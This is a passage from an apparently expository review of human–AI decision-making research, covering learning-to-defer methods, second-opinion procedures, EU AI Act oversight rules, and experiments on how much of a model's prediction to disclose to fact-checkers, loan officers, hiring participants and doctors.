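Later work has mostly improved the mathematical guarantees. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) showed that the 2020 loss can miss a perfect division of cases even when the model and rule can represent one, and proposed a loss that finds it. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) established losses with both this guarantee and the earlier one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers a choice among several experts, including the common situation where the model already exists and only the rule needs training. Work cited in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) deals with experts who change over time and with deliberate attacks on the rule.

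There is much less evidence about how deferral works with real people. Only one of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used it. Madras and colleagues simulated a judge with a second neural network. They made this simulated judge unreliable on younger defendants, and the deferral rule learned to send it more of the older ones. The combination was more accurate than either the model or the simulated judge alone. But the simulated judge was also given data on whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which is part of what the model was predicting, so it had better private information than any real judge has.

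Dividing cases between a model and a person can also produce less fair results than either would alone. In Mozannar and Sontag's tweet experiment, the model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other tweets. For a simulated person, the gap was 3 points. When a rule sent each tweet to whichever of the two was more likely to be right, the gap rose to 45 points. Each party's gap on the tweets it receives may differ from its gap on all tweets, so an organisation has to check the fairness of the combined system.

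People can also decide for themselves when to let a model act alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI agents built on older models such as GPT-4.1. The agents could answer some questions without asking the team, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, and these teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But in 73% of cases they muted an agent later than they should have, often after it had lost them points.

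### Training a model for its user

If a person will decide some cases anyway, the model's accuracy on those cases doesn't matter. Bansal and colleagues trained models on this principle for the setting described earlier, in which someone either accepts the advice or works through the case. Their simulated person accepts the advice when the model's confidence is at least

*a* − λ / (1 + β)

where *a* is the person's own accuracy, λ (lambda) is the cost of working through a case, and β (beta) is the penalty for a mistake. With *a* = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is the 75% of the earlier example. Training for the team's payoff made the models less accurate on cases below the threshold in exchange for more high-confidence predictions.

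Bansal and colleagues tested the method on four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On all four, it reduced the payoff the team would actually have received by about 0.02 to 0.08 per case, though it usually raised a different measure calculated from the model's probabilities. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to a known mismatch between what a training method optimises and the results people care about.

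Part of the problem comes from the training measure. Suppose a model gives 80% to answers that are right 80% of the time. A person who accepts them earns 0.6 on average, more than the 0.5 from working through the case. But the measure scores each case by the probability the model gave the true answer, so these predictions score only 0.36. The model can raise that score by giving its answer with certainty or by leaving the case to the person. On one credit dataset, the linear model learned to leave every case to the person, which earned 0.5, while an ordinary model would have earned 0.575.

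In 2020 Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar also trained models to complement people. According to Mozannar and Sontag, Wilder and colleagues used a loss introduced by Madras and colleagues, which gives less weight to the model's mistakes on cases it is likely to pass to the person. Mozannar and Sontag found that this loss can fail badly; in one of their tests, the model learned never to defer. The best evidence with real participants is still Hemmer and colleagues' image experiment, described earlier.

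Training a model for a specific person or group requires cases with both a known answer and an unaided human decision, and few organisations have many of these. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to manage with fewer, using 5,000 images with human answers and 50,000 without. They trained a program on the 5,000 to predict when people make mistakes, then used its predictions in place of the missing human answers. A typical annotator was right on 95.2% of images. The annotator and model together were right on 96.3%, with the model deciding about half of the images.

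Once deferral is in use, nobody records what a person would have decided on the cases the model handles, so there is less new data. Sending a small random share of those cases to people would show whether the division is still right.

### Why confidence is not enough

A hospital needs this data even if the person and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Without it, the hospital could use a fixed rule to turn their two probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following whichever party is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, which applies to any such rule. The rule can be less accurate than both the person and the model unless it always follows the same party, except when the other is completely certain.

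The proof constructs a situation in which the rule fails. In this small version, a ward has 11 patients:

| Group | Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of disease | Model's probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Healthy | 80% | 33% |
| B | 8 | Sick | 80% | 100% |
| C | 1 | Sick | 100% | 33% |

The doctor can't distinguish group A from group B. Eight of the ten patients in those two groups are sick, so the doctor's estimate of 80% is calibrated. The model can't distinguish A from C. One in three patients across those two groups is sick, so the model's estimate of 33% is calibrated too. A hospital that averages the two probabilities will call everyone sick, as will one that follows whichever of the two is more confident. Either way, the hospital makes two mistakes, as does the doctor, while the model makes one. If there is also a second ward where the doctor and the model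 swap roles, the hospital makes four mistakes over both wards, while the doctor and the model make three each.

Of the patients in the first ward to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of being sick, exactly 80% are sick, but none are sick among those to whom the model gives 33%. A rule that called patients healthy when the doctor gave 80% and the model gave 33% would do well here, but the same method can produce a hospital where those patients are all sick. This is possible because calibration describes all the cases to which someone gives a certain probability, not the subset where the other party disagrees.

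A hospital that knew this last fact would make no mistakes in either ward. The theorem therefore does not apply when a hospital has records of how the two parties behave together, and deferral requires such records. It also does not apply when doctors are certain, because a calibrated judgment of 100% is always right. A hospital could safely let the model decide and ask doctors to overrule it only when they are certain, though being 95% sure would not be enough. Knowing that the two parties' errors are independent can also make a guarantee possible.

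The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show how often these rules fail in practice. It also applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored on accuracy. Under squared error, the average of two probabilities never does worse than the worse of the two. Still, when the players and an agent disagreed in the quiz tournament, choosing between them by the agent's stated confidence did little better than chance, although the confidence scores there were also badly calibrated.

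### Separate answers and a second opinion

An organisation can make the person's and the model's answers more independent by having the person answer without seeing the model's output. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a simple version of this in *Beyond AI advice*. If the person and the model agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides.

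With the accuracies of 70% and 80% used above, a decision can be correct in three ways:

- The person and the model are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.560
- Only the person is right, and the second person agrees: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098
- Only the model is right, and the second person agrees: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168

These add up to 82.6%. The second person has to work only on the 38% of cases where the first person and the model disagree. The advised person in the table also starts with 0.560, then gets 60% of the disagreements right, which adds 0.228 for a total of 78.8%.

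The procedure amounts to a majority vote of two people and a model, so it stops being useful when the model is much more accurate than the people. If all three make errors independently and each person is right 70% of the time, the vote is more accurate than the model alone only when the model's accuracy is below about 84%. If each person is right 60% of the time, the limit is 69%.

In practice, errors are not independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes of simulated committees were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if the members' errors had been independent.

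Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on 10 existing datasets, covering subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and rearrest. They used a computer to pair up people who had judged the same cases without AI, then compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The procedure was more accurate than advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It was also more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and made poor tie-breakers.

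| When the person and the AI disagree | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Advised person ends up right | 34% | 80% |
| Second person is right | 71% | 47% |

The advised people mostly kept their own answers, which led to many mistakes because the AI was usually right. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, but was right in under half of the cases where the AI was wrong and the first person was right. This suggests that the same cases are often hard for both people and AI.

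On these averages, the second person gets about 21 disputed cases right out of every 100 cases overall. Following the AI in every disagreement would also get 21 right. So the procedure is clearly better than giving people advice, but on average it seems to do no better than the AI alone. The comparison with advice also somewhat favours the procedure, because the procedure uses more human work. An organisation that can provide a second opinion in a third of its cases could also provide one to people who receive advice.

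How well the procedure works depends heavily on who settles the disagreements. When the second person was one of the less accurate participants, the procedure did worse than giving people the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff settle the disagreements, so they would see only the disputed cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was also right about 12 percentage points less often than people who received advice. If the AI's mistakes are the most harmful ones, the gain in average accuracy may not make up for this.

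The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a 2025 study by Nikolas Zöller and co-authors, who combined diagnoses from medical professionals and five language models on more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but groups that included both people and models did best. Adding a single model to a group of people helped, and so did adding a person to a group of models, because people often knew the diagnosis when the models failed. The cases were open-ended, with many possible diagnoses, so two wrong answers would seldom match. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and people may add less to current ones.

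Fixed rules also lose the benefits of discussion. A vote on a yes-or-no question can only produce an answer that someone already gave. In the quiz tournament, teams that discussed the agents' suggestions found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither they nor the agents had it at first.

### When a person has to decide

Law or policy can rule out some of these arrangements. Bansal and colleagues cite Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is newer and covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services.

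The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. The oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy. The article does not require a person to decide every case, so it seems to allow deferral if somebody monitors the cases the model decides and can step in. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

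Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed the high-risk rules without changing the article's wording. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most of the technical standards that companies would use to comply are unfinished. Only one, on quality management, had appeared as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

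When a person must make every decision, an organisation can still choose which cases come with the model's advice. The radiologists described earlier did better with predictions near zero and worse with intermediate ones, so a hospital might show only predictions near zero. The procedure with a second person also meets this requirement, because at least one person has independently reached every final answer. Having someone approve each of the model's decisions would formally satisfy a policy, but a person who approves everything adds cost and catches no errors.

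Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause this bias. Article 14 doesn't mention under-reliance. Yet in Berger and colleagues' data, people who received the AI's advice adopted its answer in only about a third of the disagreements where it was right. A warning about trusting AI too much could make them adopt it even less often.

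## Choosing how much of the prediction to disclose

Once an organisation has decided which cases people will handle, it has to choose what to tell them about each one. If a model predicts a 62% probability of disease for a patient, the screen could show "62%", "disease likely", a yellow light or nothing. A disclosure policy fixes what the person sees for each possible prediction. There are too many possible policies to test them all, and it is hard to guess how people will react to an untested one.

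*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) presents a way to predict, from a test of one such policy, how well any other will work. The study used online fact-checkers. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment described earlier.

### Measuring the response to each prediction

The method is for yes-or-no questions and takes five steps:

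1. Calibrate x, the model's probability that the answer is yes.
2. Show x itself to a sample of users, let them decide, and record whether they were right.
3. Estimate V(x), the share of correct decisions among cases where users saw x.
4. Compare V(x) with max(x, 1 − x), which is the model's own accuracy. For example, if the model gives a statement either an 80% or a 20% chance of being true, it has an 80% chance of being right on its own.
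5. Let the model decide wherever it is more accurate than V(x), and use the shape of V to choose what to show people in the remaining cases.

A perfect reasoner would never do worse than the model, because she could always copy its answer. If V(x) is below the model's accuracy, people must be misusing the prediction, and the organisation would get more right answers by letting the model decide those cases.

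The shape of V indicates whether to show people an exact prediction or a vague one. Suppose the model gives one statement a 24% chance of being true and another 81%. According to estimates from the experiment described below, people who see these figures are right 73% and 79% of the time, respectively, an average of 76%. If they instead saw the average of the two figures, about 52%, for both statements, they would be right only about 63% of the time.

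V is convex if, for every pair of predictions, the average of V at the two predictions is at least as high as V at their average. Merging predictions then never improves decisions, so full disclosure is the best policy for every case left to people. If V is strictly concave over some range, merging the predictions in that range leads to better decisions than showing them exactly. If V is linear, merging predictions makes decisions neither better nor worse.

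All this assumes that a person's chance of deciding correctly depends only on the probability they see. People who see "70%" must do equally well whether the model gave every such case 70% or gave half of them 50% and half 90%. People can still be biased, or work less when the model is confident, as long as they react only to the number. The assumption rules out wording effects, such as people reacting differently to "likely true" and "80%". It also rules out most kinds of overlap between the person's information and the model's.

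An extreme case shows why overlap is a problem. Suppose a person has the same evidence as the model and reads it equally well. When the model gives 50%, that evidence is useless, so the person is right half the time. But if the screen shows "50%" for a mixture of cases to which the model gave either 0% or 100%, the person gets them all right, because their own evidence settles each one. V(0.5) would have to be both 50% and 100%, so we could not use data from one policy to predict the results of another.

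### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia pages. About 65% of the statements were true. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) without internet access. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned the right answer after each statement.

In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the model's exact probability. On average, they were right 73.5% of the time and the model 73.3%, but there were large differences between statements.

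| Probability shown | People right, V(x) | Model right alone |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the model when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. Because V was also approximately convex, the best policy was to let the model decide outside that range and to show people the exact probability within it.

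In September 2024, another 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five policies. Agarwal and colleagues had already used V to predict the results.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides when confident; people see exact probabilities for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model decides when confident; people see only one average for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
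| People decide everything and see exact probabilities | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without individual predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |

For the policy with a single average, the best range to leave to people was slightly narrower, about 39% to 68%, and people saw "57%" for every statement in that range. The policy with three probabilities showed 24%, 57% or 81%, much as a traffic light shows one of three colours.

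Letting the model decide when it was confident beat both the model alone and every policy in which people decided everything. The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the model alone. Most of that gain came from dividing the statements well between the model and people, and almost none came from people using the predictions. V is nearly straight in the uncertain range, so showing people exact probabilities for the uncertain statements added 0.2 points, a difference well within chance.

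The predictions are much more useful when people must make every decision themselves. They raised people's accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, still slightly below the model's own accuracy. Showing only three probability values worked as well as showing exact probabilities.

The forecast was most clearly wrong for people without individual predictions, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues had forecast their accuracy from V(0.65), because 65% of all statements were true. But V(0.65) describes statements about which the model was fairly unsure, while people without predictions judged every kind of statement. The statements on which the model was confident were probably easier for people too, which is a mild form of the overlap that the assumption rules out.

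People who saw exact probabilities also did worse than in the first stage. Because the policy was the same both times, this shows that V can change somewhat between groups or sessions, but it isn't evidence against the assumption. Because of the two misses, showing predictions raised accuracy by 3.5 points instead of the predicted 6.2. A hospital could reasonably use the method to choose between policies, but should be more cautious about the predicted size of a gain.

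The method predicted how often people would be right much better than unaided accuracy, which deferral methods often use. Under the policy with three probabilities, people were right 73% of the time when shown a probability of 24%, and 78% of the time when shown 81%. V had predicted 73% and 79%. Unaided accuracy on the same groups of statements would have given predictions of 61% and 74%, because it leaves out how people change their answers after seeing a prediction.

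### Effort and overconfidence

Predictions did reduce effort. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when they saw a prediction of 100% than when they saw one of 50%. Showing exact probabilities cut the average time per statement from 48 seconds to 45, and people used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. But the drop in effort hardly affected the quality of the evidence they found, except on statements that the model rated very likely to be false. The loss was too small to make vague predictions better than exact ones.

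An organisation that wants to save labour has a reason to prefer the policy with one average. It was about as accurate as showing people exact probabilities for the uncertain statements, but it took 16 seconds of human work per statement instead of 20, counting the statements the model decided.

People relied too little on the predictions, mostly because they were overconfident about their own evidence. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people would have been 2.2 points more accurate if they had weighed the predictions and their own evidence correctly. Correcting only their overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, and correcting only AI neglect would have added 0.1. The researchers did not preregister this analysis.

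These fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of about 1.6 in the formula described earlier, and the model's evidence about 0.8. Both weights should be close to 1. Suppose half of all statements are true, a person's own evidence favours "true" by 7 to 3, and the model's evidence favours "false" by 3 to 1.

| Weights used | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 44% |
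| Own evidence 1.6, model 0.8 | 62% |
| Own evidence 1.6, model corrected to 1 | 56% |
| Own evidence corrected to 1, model 0.8 | 49% |

Only correcting the weight on the person's own evidence changes the answer to "false". Telling these people to trust the AI more would have had little effect. The radiologists, by contrast, gave their own evidence about the right weight and the model's evidence far too little.

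A designer could exaggerate the predictions to make up for such biases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to do this when people take every figure at face value, which includes showing 100% whenever the true figure is at least 75%. If people decided every case, this would raise accuracy from 73.5% to 74.7%. But once people learned what the inflated figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than with honest predictions, because the exaggeration hides real differences between cases.

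### A more accurate model

V describes people's responses, so Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with the predictions of a newer model without running another experiment. Their newer model was GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, a leading model in mid-2026, and they used a sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see exact probabilities | 74.1% | 83.0% |
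| Best division between people and model | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The gain from the best division over the model alone falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. The 2.3 points are a prediction for this sample, and the second stage measured 1.6. (Figures in the table are rounded.) People still receive about one statement in seven, but most of these are near the edge of the range where people do better, so giving them to people adds little. If people had to decide every statement after seeing exact probabilities, they would do slightly better than the model alone with GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse with Sol.

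Even 0.4 points may be too high. The original participants were right 62% of the time on statements that GPT-4o, without looking anything up, rated at 50%. People will probably do worse than that on statements Sol is still unsure about after searching the web, because they search the same web. Agarwal and colleagues also checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the recorded answer, and found that the recorded answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

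The result is specific to a task where the person has little information the model can't get. A doctor who has examined the patient might do much better than 62% on cases the model rates at 50%. That would make V higher in the middle and keep more cases with the doctor, even as the model improved.

### When the person knows nothing the model does not

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that loan specialists made better decisions when they saw less of the prediction. Their 149 participants had worked in lending for 12 years on average. They read real loan applications, approved the applicants they expected to repay, and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. Depending on the condition, they saw no prediction, the model's exact probability of repayment, or only whether that probability was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

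Specialists did best with the 50% cut-off. They were 4 percentage points more accurate than with exact probabilities and 6 more accurate than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with exact probabilities. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let them choose which kind of help to get, more than half preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to exact probabilities.

A rougher signal can help because it groups predictions that people would wrongly reject with stronger ones that they would accept. Suppose half of all applicants repay. An officer reads an application and puts the chance of repayment at 25%. The model, which uses the same application and other data, puts it at 60%. The officer should approve the loan, because the model's estimate already accounts for the officer's evidence. But an officer who treats the two judgements as independent will multiply the odds, arrive at 33% and reject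 the loan. If the screen shows only "above 50%", and scores above 50% average 80%, the officer will make the same mistake but arrive at 57% and approve the loan.

The yes-or-no signal can also make decisions worse. Suppose the officer's own estimate is 10% and the model's is 95%. If the officer sees the exact score, they raise their estimate to 68% and correctly approve the applicant. If they see only "above 50%", they raise it to just 31% and reject a very good applicant. The yes-or-no signal helps overall only if cases where people would wrongly reject a moderate prediction are more common than cases where they need to see an extreme one to change their minds.

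Two conditions made this trade worthwhile for the loan specialists. Their own judgements contained nothing useful that the model's score lacked, so following the model was always the right decision. The specialists also had to make the final decision themselves. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that the 50% cut-off closed 40% of the gap between decisions with exact scores and the best possible ones, which implies that specialists still did about 6 points worse than if they had always followed the model. A lender would do better to let the model decide if the law allowed it.

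The fact-checking data support this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, when people decided every case, they would agree with the model most often if they saw a yes-or-no signal with a cut-off just above 50%. Exact probabilities would in theory make them slightly more accurate, because fact-checkers often knew something the model didn't and had good reason to overrule it when it was unsure.

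V may not predict the effect of a rough signal in a setting like lending, because people and the model share so much evidence that the key assumption fails. Where people and the model share this much evidence, an organisation should directly compare showing a yes-or-no signal with showing the model's exact prediction. This probably applies to X-ray clinics.

The best cut-off depends on the stakes. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that it is usually close to the score at which someone with no other information would switch decisions. In the experiment this was 50%, because both kinds of mistake were equally bad. If a bad loan loses four times what a good one earns, a lender should approve only when the chance of repayment is at least 80%, and the screen should show whether the score is at least 80%. The rule works less well if the people who follow the signal differ greatly from those who ignore it,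 or if a small change in the cut-off would change who follows it.

The best signal might also differ from person to person. Men gained almost four times as much from AI assistance as women, and less experienced specialists gained more than experienced ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a cut-off for each specialist from past decisions would add another 2.5 points, and have registered a follow-up experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), to test this. For the fact-checkers, the equivalent predicted gain was at most half a point.

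### When a vague prediction keeps people checking

Another reason to disclose less is that exact predictions can discourage useful work. The person in the earlier example always finds the right answer by working through a case, but accepts advice that has at least a 75% chance of being right. Suppose the model gives half the cases a 60% chance of being true and the other half 80%. If the screen shows these figures, the person works through the first half, accepts the model's answer on the rest, and is right 90% of the time. If it shows "70%" for every case, the person works through them all and gets them all right.

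Here V is not convex. It is 100% while the person keeps checking, drops to 75% where checking stops, and then rises again as the model becomes more certain. The organisation gets more accurate decisions, but the person does twice the work. With the payoffs used earlier, the person's average payoff falls from 0.55 to 0.50 per case.

Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, studies a related case in which opening a review has a fixed cost. The best advice then focuses on whether the reviewer should open the case and omits finer distinctions. Two cases may even receive the same message when the reviewer would have decided them in opposite ways without a review.

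Withholding detail to keep people checking, like choosing a weaker AI, makes sense only if careful people outperform the model. The fact-checkers did not check reliably enough to meet that condition. A hospital could look for a displayed probability at which both V and the number of follow-up tests fall sharply, and try merging the predictions on either side of it.

### Recommendations that allow for what people know

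Many systems show a recommended action instead of a probability. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) shows that recommending whatever the model would do on its own can be a mistake when people reliably handle some cases themselves.

In the experiment, 1,083 people decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. An applicant's quality depended on both role and personality type. Participants could also consult a chart of the whole applicant pool.

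| Type | Engineering | Sales | Communications | Predictive recommendation | Complementary recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad | Don't hire | Don't hire |
| B, C | Good | Good | Bad | Hire | Hire |
| D | Good | Good | Good | Hire | Hire |
| E | Good | Bad | Good | Hire | Don't hire |

The predictive algorithm recommended whatever was right for most applicants of each type. The complementary algorithm did the same but ignored engineers, because anyone who knew the role could see that every engineer was good. Their recommendations differed only for type E, where three of the five applicants were good but only one of the three non-engineers was.

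If people followed every recommendation, they would be right for 76% of applicants with the predictive algorithm and 72% with the complementary one. But if they overruled any recommendation to reject an engineer and followed the rest, they would be right for 84% with the predictive algorithm and 88% with the complementary one.

McLaughlin and Spiess also tested two "triage" versions, which made no recommendation for types B and C.

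| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, with some recommendations withheld | 78.8% |
| Complementary, with some recommendations withheld | 80.1% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |

Participants using the complementary algorithm did better than both people without recommendations and the best the algorithm could do alone. They ignored about a quarter of its recommendations, and doing so generally helped. The algorithm made a recommendation for every applicant, although *Designing AI That Keeps Human Decision-Makers in Mind* (McDowell, 2025), a Stanford article about the study, describes it as making them only where people were likely to be unsure or wrong.

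A perfect reasoner would have done best with the complementary algorithm that withheld some recommendations, making only one mistake in 25. Real participants did no better with it than with the simpler version, and the difference could have been due to chance. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people perform worse when rules are complicated. Among the 376 participants who misunderstood something about their algorithm, most of the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

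The experiment did not include full disclosure. If participants had seen the personality type, they could have looked up the right decision for every applicant. Showing them only the probability would also have revealed the type, since only type A had a 40% chance of being good and only type E had 60%. The study is therefore evidence about which action to recommend, but it doesn't show that recommending an action is better than showing the prediction.

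### Learning what to disclose from past decisions

The hiring experiment was also unusual because its designers knew exactly what the participants knew. For ordinary organisations, McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule that uses only past decisions made without AI and their outcomes. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule for each type of applicant is:

- Recommend hiring if at least half of those whom people rejected were good.
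- Recommend against hiring if at least half of those whom people hired were bad.
- Otherwise, make no recommendation.

The rule targets cases where people, deciding on their own, are wrong so often that the opposite decision would be better. It is safe if people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation that would correct a mistake as one that would cause a mistake, and if seeing recommendations doesn't worsen the decisions they make for themselves.

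This caution limits what the rule can achieve. For the unaided participants' decisions, the rule would recommend hiring types B to E and make no recommendation for type A, because only 43% of the type A applicants they hired were bad. A less cautious version assumes that people are good at telling which recommendations to follow. It matches the complementary algorithm, by the researchers' formula, only if people are more than about four times as likely to follow a recommendation when it corrects a mistake. The rule also needs outcomes for rejected applicants, which few employers have.

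Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, instead learn when to show a prediction at all. They need records in which different people judged the same case with and without it. From these they estimate, for each kind of case,

value of disclosure = error rate without the prediction − error rate with it

Suppose doctors misread 30% of blurred scans without a prediction and 20% with one, while for clear scans the rates are 10% and 12%. Predictions reduce the error rate by 10 percentage points for blurred scans but raise it by 2 points for clear ones, so the hospital should show them only for blurred scans. If it can afford predictions for only some blurred scans, it should start with those where the expected gain is largest. Showing predictions selectively makes sense when they are expensive to obtain, or when they help in some kinds of cases and do harm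 in others, and the hospital can tell in advance which are which.

Errors in the estimates can make the learned policy worse than never showing a prediction, but Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse. Suppose the estimated values are typically off by 5 points, and the hospital shows predictions in a quarter of cases, each with an estimated gain of at least 2 points. The overall error rate can then be at most 2 points higher than with no predictions.

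Their rule uses only facts about the case that are available before disclosure. If a rule depends on the prediction itself, a blank screen also carries information. The earlier suggestion was that a hospital show radiologists only predictions near zero. A radiologist who knew this rule would learn from a blank screen that the prediction was higher. If the hidden predictions averaged 35%, the key assumption behind V implies that a blank screen would have the same effect as showing "35%". A designer who assumes that radiologists are unaided in these cases will misjudge the result.

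In simulations and on existing datasets, the learned policy beat both showing every prediction and showing none. In two experiments with people, Giacchetta and colleagues compared it with letting participants choose when to see the support information. The learned policy led to better decisions on one task and about equally good ones on the other. The researchers also replaced participants' answers with the model's wherever participants had seen its prediction. The results suggested that the difference may arise because people are less willing to follow advice that appears automatically than advice they have asked for.

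## Showing confidence scores and sets of possible answers

Many systems show the model's confidence alongside its prediction, and designers usually try to calibrate this score. But calibration describes an average over all cases with the same score, and the user has often already formed a view of the particular case. Among patients whom a doctor already suspects of having a disease, a higher calibrated score can go with a lower chance of having it.

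### When a calibrated score misleads

Suppose a doctor decides which of 200 patients she suspects of having a disease, and then sees a model's score for each.

| | Score of 20% | Score of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects the disease | 16 of 20 sick (80%) | 36 of 80 sick (45%) |
| Doctor doesn't suspect it | 4 of 80 sick (5%) | 4 of 20 sick (20%) |
| All patients | 20 of 100 sick | 40 of 100 sick |

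The score is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's suspicions are also a good guide to who is sick. Yet among the patients she suspects, those with lower scores are more often sick. This could happen if the model uses only a scan, while the doctor has also talked to the patient. If she is suspicious despite a low score, her reason is probably something the patient told her. If the score is higher, she may be suspicious only because she saw the same shadow on the scan that raised the score.

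If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should treat only the suspected patients with a score of 20%, which leads to 48 mistakes. But someone who takes a higher score as a stronger reason to treat wouldn't do that, and the best they can do is treat all the suspected patients, which leads to 56 mistakes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this can happen even when the model makes the best possible use of its own data.

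The proposed remedy is a condition called human-alignment, which requires that the chance of disease never fall as long as neither the score nor the person's own confidence falls. If this holds, someone who takes a higher score as a stronger sign of disease can make the best decisions that the score and their own confidence allow. If the condition is slightly violated, the loss is at most proportional to the violation.

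Calibrating the score separately at each level of the person's confidence secures the condition:

1. Collect past cases in which people gave their own confidence before seeing the model's score.
2. Group the cases by that confidence.
3. Within each group, sort the cases by the model's score and cut them into equal-sized bins.
4. For a new case, show how often the outcome occurred in the matching bin.

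In the example, the doctor would see 80% or 45% for patients she suspects and 5% or 20% for the others. She has to record her own view first, and the hospital needs enough past cases to fill every bin.

The new score also includes her suspicion, so if she treats the 45% as separate evidence and combines it with her own view, she will arrive at 67% and treat a group in which most patients are healthy. Human-alignment makes it possible to read the score well, but a hospital would still have to tell its doctors what the score includes.

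Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also examined existing data on 471 people who each did one of four tasks with advice. The alignment condition came closest to holding when people identified cities from photographs, which was also the only task where people with advice did better than the advice alone. Four tasks are too few to show that alignment was the reason.

### A card game with a calibrated AI

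Two years later, the same researchers tested the idea with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The game then picked a card at random from the pile, and participants guessed its colour and gave their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could revise their guess.

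The researchers calibrated the AI by having each probability it showed apply to two piles, one with a share of red cards above that figure and the other with a share below it by the same amount. They controlled alignment through the cards people saw. In the least aligned group, they biased the cards shown towards the AI's figure, so a pile with more red cards than the AI indicated looked less red than it was.

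| Cards shown | Worst violation of alignment |
|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the AI's figure | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the AI's figure | 0.20 |
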